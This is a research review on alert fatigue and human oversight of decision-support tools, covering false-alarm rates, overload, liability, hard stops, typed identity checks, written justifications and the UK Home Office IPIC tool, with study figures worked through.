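Article 14 of the Act does not itself require evidence that anyone carried out the oversight, but other articles require records that provide some of it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and for remote face recognition the logs must identify the people who verified a match. Organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months. When police use face recognition to search recorded footage, Article 26 also requires them to document each use in the case file, and forbids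 them to rely on a match alone for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

An inspector could use these records to count the matches and see who confirmed each one, which would supply some of the figures missing from the US evidence. But a name in the log shows only that an officer acknowledged the match. Two officers could confirm a match within seconds without comparing the faces, and the log would still list both as having verified it.

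## Why do people skip or click through required steps?

People skip or click through required steps largely because many of the prompts are irrelevant or repeated. This explanation has the best evidence, from both laboratory experiments and clinics, but it doesn't explain every case. Clinicians in Penda's trial, for instance, often failed to follow red alerts that gave sound advice. Time pressure, badly timed advice and confidence in one's own judgement may also contribute. Fear of being sued may too, although the experiments on this have tested how people judge doctors, not what doctors do.

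### Why a fairly accurate tool can give mostly false alerts

Developers often describe a tool's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of real problems that set off an alert, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases that don't. Users instead notice the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that a system can have high sensitivity and specificity and still have a very low positive predictive value if the problem is rare.

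Suppose software checks 10,000 prescriptions, and 1% contain a dangerous error. With a sensitivity of 80%, it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous prescriptions. With a specificity of 90%, it also flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 990 false alerts.

Positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 80 ÷ (80 + 990) = 7.5%

A doctor would therefore meet about 12 false alerts for every true one. The other rows of the table each change one figure.

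| Problem rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 90% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 100 | 990 | 9.2% |
| 1% | 80% | 99% | 80 | 99 | 44.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 800 | 900 | 47.1% |

Nearly all the alerts come from harmless prescriptions, so catching every dangerous one would barely change what the doctor experiences. Raising specificity to 99% removes nine-tenths of the false alerts. The last row shows the original software in a place where the problem is ten times as common, so the same tool's alerts can deserve attention on one ward and very little on another.

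Raising specificity usually lowers sensitivity. If the hospital reached 99% specificity by showing only the strongest warnings, and sensitivity fell to 50%, the positive predictive value would still be 34%, but the software would miss 50 dangerous prescriptions instead of 20. Designers tend to favor sensitivity instead. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible.

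### Matching responses to an alarm's reliability

In laboratory experiments, people tend to respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

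Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while pressing it on 70% of trials wins only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). The paper disputes that people match by default.

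The loss is greater when problems are rare. Suppose doctors respond to a random 7.5% of the 1,070 alerts in the prescription example. Only about six of the 80 alerts they respond to warn of a real danger, so they ignore about 74 of the 80 real dangers.

Depending on the stakes, doctors should respond to every alert or to none, rather than to a random few. Suppose responding takes one unit of effort and has a 7.5% chance of catching a dangerous prescription. If a catch is worth 20 units, each response gains 0.075 × 20 − 1 = 0.5 units on average, so doctors should respond to every alert. If a catch is worth only 10 units, each response loses 0.25 units on average, so they should ignore them all.

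If doctors matched how often they followed alerts to how often the alerts were correct, they would override 92.5% of alerts with a positive predictive value of 7.5%, close to the rate many studies report. But doctors who recognised every real danger and dismissed every false alarm would also override 92.5%, so the override rate alone isn't enough to tell which group doctors belong to. The allergy studies from Boston and Alabama give conflicting evidence about which explanation is right.

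Doctors can also check an alert against the patient's record, while the students with the unreliable alarms apparently had nothing to check against. Manzey and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 participants, who did a simulated quality-control job alongside other tasks. When participants could not check the alarms and at most half of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number. When they could check an alarm against other data, they ignored far fewer. Making the check more laborious did not affect this, but giving participants an additional task did.

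If the same applies at work, false alarms do the most harm when people can't verify them or have too much else to do. A developer who sees only a raw command on one line can't verify the alarm, and an emergency doctor with a full waiting room may be too busy.

False alarms may also make correct warnings less useful. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner, even though it was 80% reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings gave no benefit at any level of reliability. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the only reason for the different results.

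*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Staff who received many false alerts ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched the alarms off.

### Habituation and overload

Alert fatigue could come from overload, when people receive too much information to pick out the important alerts, or from habituation, when they respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times. A hospital could relieve overload by removing some alerts, but it might need to change how an alert looks to reduce habituation.

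Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish overload from habituation as causes of alert fatigue. They analysed the records of 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. If overload was the cause, clinicians who received more alerts per visit should have accepted a smaller share of them. If habituation was the cause, acceptance of a new alert should have peaked soon after its launch and then fallen.

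The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept slightly fewer reminders in total, 0.56 per visit.

That calculation treats a difference between clinicians as if it were the effect of adding a reminder. Clinicians with more reminders also tend to have sicker patients, and Ancker and colleagues could adjust for this only roughly. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit well with a simple account of overload. The researchers suggest that patients who take many drugs may explain this.

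Other evidence on overload is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. In a trial of public health messages, the odds that recipients remembered a message fell by 41% for each extra message per week. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that users overrode.

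About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each additional five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

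A doctor who dismisses a repeated alert may be standing by an earlier decision, as with the Singapore catheter alert. This makes it hard to tell whether the doctor dismissed the alert because it was repeated or because it was irrelevant. Ancker and colleagues couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for alerts that carried little information.

To test for habituation, researchers tracked acceptance of six newly launched reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination in older patients, peaked early and then declined, probably because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

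This is weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders are few, and the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 a year. Clinicians may have grown used to pop-ups long before the new ones appeared, in which case there would be no early peak.

Other studies do show a decline. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors in Singapore spent less time on the catheter alert the more often they saw it. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, though tiredness or haste could also explain this. Habituation therefore seems to occur with some alerts, but in ordinary clinics it may matter less than the number of alerts and how many of them repeat.

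### Workload and time on shift

Ancker and colleagues found no link between clinicians' workload and how many alerts they accepted. However, they measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year. A clinician can have many visits in a year by working more days, so this measure doesn't show whether clinicians accept fewer alerts during a busy hour.

A 2026 trial in a large hospital's emergency department provides more direct evidence. For four weeks, doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED, a decision support tool built on several language models, while a parallel unit worked without it. The trial covered 1,138 patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study, even though expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate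 and the researchers detected no harm to patients.

Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). The odds are the chance of opening the tool divided by the chance of not opening it. If a doctor has a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the odds are 1.5. After four hours, the odds would fall to 1.5 × 0.72⁴ = 0.40, a 29% chance, and after eight hours the chance would be about 10%.

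Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible for the fall within a shift, but hours worked are not a measure of tiredness. Doctors may also have less use for advice late in a shift, because they may have fewer new patients and more who are waiting for results or a bed.

Tiredness within a shift also can't easily explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors presumably worked the same mix of early and late hours in the last week as in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool didn't help enough. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance.

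Use of SHAKED appears to have been voluntary, since Yesil writes of doctors opting out when they are busy. The trial is therefore evidence about how often doctors consult it when they have a choice. It can't show whether a tired doctor would read a compulsory alert.

The doctors stopped using the tool more in some cases than in others. Their odds of opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations as for others, which suggests they kept it for cases where they expected it to be worth the effort. Some of Penda's clinicians did the same with the voluntary version of AI Consult.

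Some voluntary tools keep their users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 1,028 people used over five months. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. People mostly asked it to summarise records, find information and draft notes. Help with these tasks saves doctors time, whereas a second opinion usually adds to their work. Use was fairly light, however, averaging about 15 conversations per person over the five months.

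Emergency doctors have little computer time to spare. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, a study of 20 shifts, found that they spent a median of 29.8 minutes at a computer per scheduled hour of work, including time spent on records after the shift.

### Bad timing and confidence

Advice can arrive after the user has decided, as it did in Kenya when clinicians had already explained a plan to the patient. It can also arrive too early. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they open a chart with "a very specific goal", and that updating the patient's resuscitation status is not a priority at that moment. People may therefore dismiss even a correct and important alert because they opened the chart to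 do something else. Most of the reminders in the New York study also appeared when clinicians opened the record, which may be one reason the typical clinician accepted only about 19% of them.

The same interviews suggest that people don't object to interruptions as such. One doctor wanted an alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day tracking test results.

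Users may also think the advice is meant for someone else. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, researchers gave emergency doctors lists of possible diagnoses and then interviewed them. The doctors tended to think the tool would help other clinicians rather than themselves, and they disagreed about whether it was suitable for learners. They also complained that the lists were not tailored to the emergency department, so confidence was not the only reason for their reluctance.

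In New York, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts (0.9% versus 0.2%). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer more to the software because they have less training in pharmacology. But even nurse practitioners overrode almost all of the alerts.

One theory is that people follow a machine when they trust it more than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 80 students, who sorted good products from faulty ones with help from a system that was right 90% or 70% of the time. The researchers set the difficulty so that people working alone would be right about 80% of the time. A sensible person would therefore follow the 90% system and ignore the 70% one.

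The students followed the better system too little, and partly followed the worse one. Those who trusted the system more relied on it more, but confidence in their own ability had no effect. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that users may treat the job as teamwork and give the machine a share of the decisions, whether or not its accuracy justifies this. If so, telling overconfident professionals to be humbler may do little to make them follow good advice. However, the study used a simple task with small cash prizes, and an experienced doctor's confidence may affect reliance differently.

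### The risk of being sued

Doctors may also consider how a court would view their response to a tool. A physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Others worried about cases where their own assessment differed from the tool's.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research into this worry, which used mock jurors because there are few legal precedents. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. In one case, the abnormality was bleeding in the brain.

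| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer blamed the radiologist if they also learned the AI's error rate.

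These results give radiologists a reason to accept an AI's findings even when they think the AI is wrong. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders another scan, and the patient bears the worry and often part of the cost, whereas a radiologist who rejects a true alarm may lose a lawsuit. This incentive is largely the same whether the advice is good or bad, so it could raise a tool's acceptance rate while making some decisions worse.

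The incentive is weaker when the AI recommends something unusual. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). People in the US and Germany rated a doctor's decision about a chemotherapy dose that harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US participants rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness on average, and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to matter. Ratings from the study's 248 German physicians, who represented the experts that German courts rely on, showed a similar pattern.

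Legal risk could instead lead doctors not to consult the tool. In the brain-bleed case, using AI lowered the radiologist's legal risk if the AI also missed the bleed, and raised it if the AI found the bleed. Based on those percentages, the average risk per missed bleed would be higher with AI than without it if the AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds the radiologist missed. But a radiologist with a good AI should also miss fewer bleeds, so the total risk could still be lower.

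The comparison also leaves out the doctor who has a tool and chooses not to open it. The jurors in the first row of the table heard nothing about AI, and they might have been harsher if they had known that the doctor could have opened a tool and seen a warning. Where consultation is mandatory, skipping it can itself leave a record that a patient's lawyer could use, so avoidance makes more sense for voluntary tools. The emergency doctors showed a hint of it in their interviews. They wanted the diagnostic tool to read the patient's record but insisted that its output stay out of that record, though they may have had other reasons, such as keeping the notes short.

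Jurors also seem to care how the doctor used the tool. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist rejected the finding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Radiologists who know this have a reason to record a second reading even if they don't do it carefully.

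## Which design features change compliance?

The features with the best evidence either make users do something specific to the case, such as re-entering the patient's identity or writing a reason, or show them how they compare with colleagues. Blocking an order outright has a large effect, but the main trial of it ended early because the alert delayed some patients' treatment. The evidence for severity levels, better-targeted alerts and less intrusive messages is weaker because it comes mostly from past records and comparisons between hospitals.

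### Blocking the order

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a hard stop, which the team began in August 2006 at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. The hard stop was for orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

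The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to two groups. One group continued to get only the phone calls, while the researchers recorded when an alert would have appeared. The other group got a pop-up that blocked the order, with instructions to contact the pharmacy if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the pop-up without a pharmacist only by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. This exception is presumably why the researchers call the alert "nearly" a hard stop.

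The researchers counted an alert as followed if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians followed 57% of the 194 alerts. In the comparison group, clinicians did not reorder the drug in 13.5% of the 148 cases where an alert would have appeared, so the net effect was about 44 percentage points. The share of cases in which clinicians reordered the drug was 43% with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds.

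The alert also delayed or blocked drugs needed by four of the 52 patients it concerned. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

The university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it at first questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. After seeing the four cases, the board ended the trial early. It is still unclear whether the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not check how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

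The alert's effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the two groups still differed at the end. The decline is surprising because the software kept blocking the same orders. Clinicians may have learned how to get an order through, though they used the pneumonia exception for only seven overrides.

In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advises that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A hard alert makes sense in that case because a doctor would hardly ever have a good reason to prescribe the drug. It is more difficult to justify for warfarin and the antibiotic, since some patients need both.

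### Getting around a hard stop

A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues covered 32 articles on hard stops, and most of the articles reported some improvement in care. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, both kinds of alert led doctors to renew orders for physical restraints more often, with no difference between them. No study compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients, so the Pennsylvania trial remains an important warning.

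Ten studies in the review reported what users thought of hard stops, and three found poor acceptance. In one, the software would not let doctors finish a note until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors said they avoided the note template, and they recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. In the third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

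A hard stop can make compliance look better than it is, because the log contains no override if a doctor enters a false value and the alert never appears. The successful projects in the review involved users in the design, went through several versions and responded quickly to complaints. One also attributed its good reception to how rarely the alert appeared.

### Re-entering the patient's identity

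A doctor with several records open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of two ways to prevent this, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them, while another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A third group had no extra step.

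Adelman and colleagues identified likely errors by counting orders that a clinician placed, promptly withdrew, and then placed for another patient. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. Typing the patient's details reduced the odds of these events by 40% (95% confidence interval 29% to 50%). The single click reduced them by only 16% (2% to 28%), though that is still more than one might expect from a step that users can complete without reading.

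Typing probably works better because the software can check the answer. A doctor who opens Mr Jones's record thinking it is Mr Smith's will type the wrong initials, and the order screen will stay closed. But a doctor who has to type a reason for overriding an alert can usually enter a single letter and continue. The identity check can still fail if the doctor copies the details from the screen without thinking about who the patient is.

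Other hospitals have had similar results. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35% fall in wrong-patient near misses during an eight-week project with a typed identity check. It also cites a study by Green and colleagues, who made users wait 2.5 seconds before they could close a patient-verification box. Errors fell by 30% in the short term. A forced wait at least prevents the sub-second dismissals that were common with the Singapore catheter alert.

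The main drawback is the added time. According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, typing the details took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. In the emergency department, typing them took 6.2 seconds on average and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system well. At 6.6 seconds per session, a doctor who opens the order screen 100 times in a shift would lose about 11 minutes.

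The value of the typed check depends on how common the errors are. If one session in 1,000 contains a wrong-patient order and the check prevents 40% of them, it prevents one error per 2,500 sessions. At 6.6 seconds per session, that takes about four and a half hours of clinicians' time, which seems reasonable if the order would have reached the patient. But the trial counted only errors that clinicians quickly noticed themselves, which are the least dangerous kind. The check may prevent unnoticed errors equally well, but the trial couldn't measure them.

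### Writing a reason that colleagues can read

Many hospitals ask for a reason when a doctor overrides a drug alert, and the answers are often meaningless. A 2016 trial led by Meeker got better results with a stricter version of this request, applied to antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections* describes the trial's design, which covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

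The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three measures. The first was an alert that warned against antibiotics and suggested other treatments. The second required doctors who prescribed an antibiotic to write a justification in their own words in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. The third was an email comparing each doctor's prescribing with that of the best performers.

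The table shows how often doctors prescribed antibiotics inappropriately. The rates come from MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, and the last column comes from a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP).

| Practices | Before | At the end | Extra fall compared with no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 percentage points |
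| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 percentage points |

The alert that only suggested other treatments did not significantly reduce prescribing compared with no intervention. Doctors received relevant advice but could ignore it without giving a reason.

Prescribing also fell by nearly half in the practices with no measure. AAFP attributes this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is observing them. Without these practices for comparison, the researchers would have credited the written justification with a fall of 18 percentage points instead of 7.

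*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies (89%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%). Some of this gap probably comes from improvements that would have happened without the alert.

Requiring a justification may have worked because doctors didn't want colleagues to read a weak excuse under their name, or because writing one took more effort than dropping the prescription. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. A doctor could also have avoided the prompt by recording a diagnosis that does call for antibiotics, which would lower the measured rate without changing the treatment.

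A year after the prompts stopped, doctors who had been required to write justifications were no longer doing significantly better than the comparison group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The improvement apparently depended on the prompts, so a clinic that adopts them should expect to keep them.

A newer trial is testing whether written justifications work when the software prompts doctors for them only in risky cases. Under the 2026 protocol for *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a machine-learning model identifies patients with a raised risk of overdose. For these patients, doctors see a prompt when they start an opioid, order a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative). If this works, most prescriptions would need no extra step.

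### When only disagreement requires a reason

Asking for a reason makes one choice more work than the other. In the antibiotic trial, the extra work fell on doctors who went against well-established guidelines, so it mostly discouraged bad decisions. If the advice is often wrong, the same requirement discourages people from correcting it.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to migrants' records and recommends which cases officials should consider for immigration action. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International uses documents it obtained through freedom of information requests to show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with large backlogs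 will therefore approve recommendations without examining them.

The Home Office disputes that the tool pushes officials towards acceptance. ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on one of the requests, records the department's position that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in the main casework system, so accepting takes some work too, which may partly offset the work of explaining a rejection.

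In August 2025, Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the regulator, alleging that "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept a recommendation without giving reasons. We would expect this from software that doesn't ask for reasons, and the lack of reasons doesn't show whether the official examined the case. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still calls the tool opaque.

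The documents show that the friction is one-sided, but not how much it changes decisions. Measuring the effect would require comparing acceptance rates with and without the rule.

Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. Reading a file takes four minutes and explaining a rejection takes five. Reading every file and explaining the ten rejections would take 450 minutes, only 50 of them spent on explanations. The official would therefore save far more time by not reading the files than by avoiding the explanations. This suggests that the rule requiring explanations matters most when an official has read a file and is undecided, because accepting the recommendation then saves five minutes.

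Requiring a reason for acceptance as well would remove that difference, but it would encourage checking only if the reason were hard to write without reading the case. Officials who could paste "recommendation appropriate" into every box would soon do so.

Asking people to justify their decisions may make them more careful with AI advice. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students each received eight suggestions, some sound and some flawed, from a language model for revising a piece of writing. Some students only had to choose which suggestions to accept, while others also had to justify their decisions in writing. The students who wrote justifications accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the others did.

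The students became more selective, which is a better result than a general fall in acceptance. But about 16% of the responses in the justification group still showed students accepting suggestions unselectively. The students also had only eight decisions to make. A caseworker or doctor who makes dozens a day might soon start justifying them with stock phrases.

### Severity levels and better-targeted alerts

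If people dismiss warnings because most are irrelevant, designers can try to show fewer of them or make the important ones stand out. A tiered system marks each alert with its level of risk and may interrupt the user only for the highest level. Penda's red, yellow and green results are one example.

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether severity tiers increase compliance. Doctors may follow more of the top-level warnings because of how the warnings look, or because they concern more dangerous mistakes. A fair test would show doctors the same warning with and without a severity level.

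Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, cite an earlier study in which compliance with drug interaction alerts rose when the software ranked them by severity. In their own review of 39 articles, however, prescribers did not appear to accept more advice when alerts were ranked this way, when they had to give a reason for an override, or when a button let them make the correction in one click. These comparisons are rough because the studies covered different hospitals and different kinds of warning.

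Other designers try to remove alerts that are unlikely to help. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes how Siru Liu and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on two years of its users' responses to predict which alerts users would dismiss. They turned the model's predictions into rules that people could read. For example, users were less likely to accept a breast cancer screening reminder if the patient was in a hospice, so the hospital could stop showing the reminder for such patients.

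In one study, researchers examined 1,727 suggested changes to alerts. Staff had since made 76 of these changes by hand, and clinicians supported another 20 in interviews. Together, these 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly 3 million alerts.

Human review is essential because the model predicts which alerts users dismiss, not which ones they should dismiss. If doctors at a hospital wrongly override most kidney-related alerts, a model trained on the hospital's records could suggest removing them, even though they are among the warnings those doctors most need. At Vanderbilt, only about one suggestion in 18 was supported by a later change or by clinicians.

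Removing 9.3% of alerts would be welcome, but it may not make users more likely to follow the rest. Suppose users accept 100 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 93 that they would have dismissed. The acceptance rate rises from 10% to about 11%, although users behave as before. Prescribing improves only if they then pay more attention to the other 907. Liu and colleagues plan a study at several hospitals of how such changes affect patients.

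Alerts meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments have a mixed record. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review from December 2025, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of such alerts. It also found favourable results in five of 13 studies that changed the ready-made groups and lists of orders from which doctors choose. Changing a list adds no interruption, and a good default could prevent mistakes like the phenytoin overdose.

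### Sending alerts to pharmacists

An alert can also go to someone with more time or more relevant knowledge. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that had searched patients' records for changes to the prescription, and redirecting alerts in this way was the only alternative that appeared to make prescribers accept more advice. Three studies that also counted clicks inside the alert found lower acceptance rates with that method (26%, 40% and 18%) than by searching records (41%, 66% and 47%).

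Prescribers accepted an average of 39% of the advice in pop-ups and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. In four of the seven studies without pop-ups, the alerts went to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber. Two other studies used letters or faxes, and in the last one the prescriber started the check. The review left out hard stops because it was about what prescribers do when they are free to choose.

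Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists word their advice more politely than a pop-up in large red capitals, spare doctors some of the detail, and filter out irrelevant warnings. Filtering would raise the acceptance rate even if doctors treated each piece of advice as before, but it could also reduce the number of prescriptions changed. For example, if pharmacists pass on 30 of 100 alerts and doctors accept 62% of them, about 19 prescriptions change, compared with 39 if doctors see all 100 as pop-ups and accept 39%. Those 19 may well be the changes that matter, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone.

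The Leuven study gives more direct evidence that pharmacists can persuade doctors when a pop-up has failed. Doctors there took most of the pharmacists' advice about warnings the doctors had already overridden. The pharmacists questioned only a small share of the overrides, so much of their success probably came from choosing the right cases. This approach also takes pharmacists' time, which a pop-up doesn't.

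A randomised trial could measure the benefit more reliably. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*, a recent attempt, tested notices that didn't interrupt prescribers and came with support from a pharmacist. However, a programming error disrupted the notices for the final seven months, which left the trial with less statistical power than planned. Many of the prescribers were also receiving alerts from another trial, including one that offered to put them in touch with a pharmacist.

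### Changing how the information looks

Designers can also replace pop-ups with messages that users can read without stopping. At the Seoul hospital where warnings appear beneath the order, Cha and colleagues found that doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts over 18 months. This rate is lower than at most hospitals with pop-ups, and the researchers suggest the design may be the reason.

The comparison is weak because the hospital did not show anyone the same alerts in pop-up form. The researchers also inferred overrides from changes to the order, which tends to give a lower override rate than counting clicks.

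Compliance also declined with the less intrusive design. The override rate began to rise faster after a year, and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts. Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year of use, doctors may have become both familiar with the alerts and fatigued by them.

Some changes to the display help without giving a warning. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. Doctors placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed the patient's photograph. Unlike typing the patient's initials, this takes none of the doctor's time. But the study was not randomised, and patients with a photograph may have differed from those without. For instance, staff might be less likely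 to photograph someone who arrives unconscious, and the department may also be most hurried at those times.

### Telling people how they compare

Unlike an alert, feedback about past decisions doesn't interrupt anyone during a visit. In the antibiotic trial, doctors received emails showing how many inappropriate prescriptions they had written and how their rate compared with that of top performers. Doctors could ignore the emails, as they could a pop-up, but the emails drew attention to a pattern rather than a single case.

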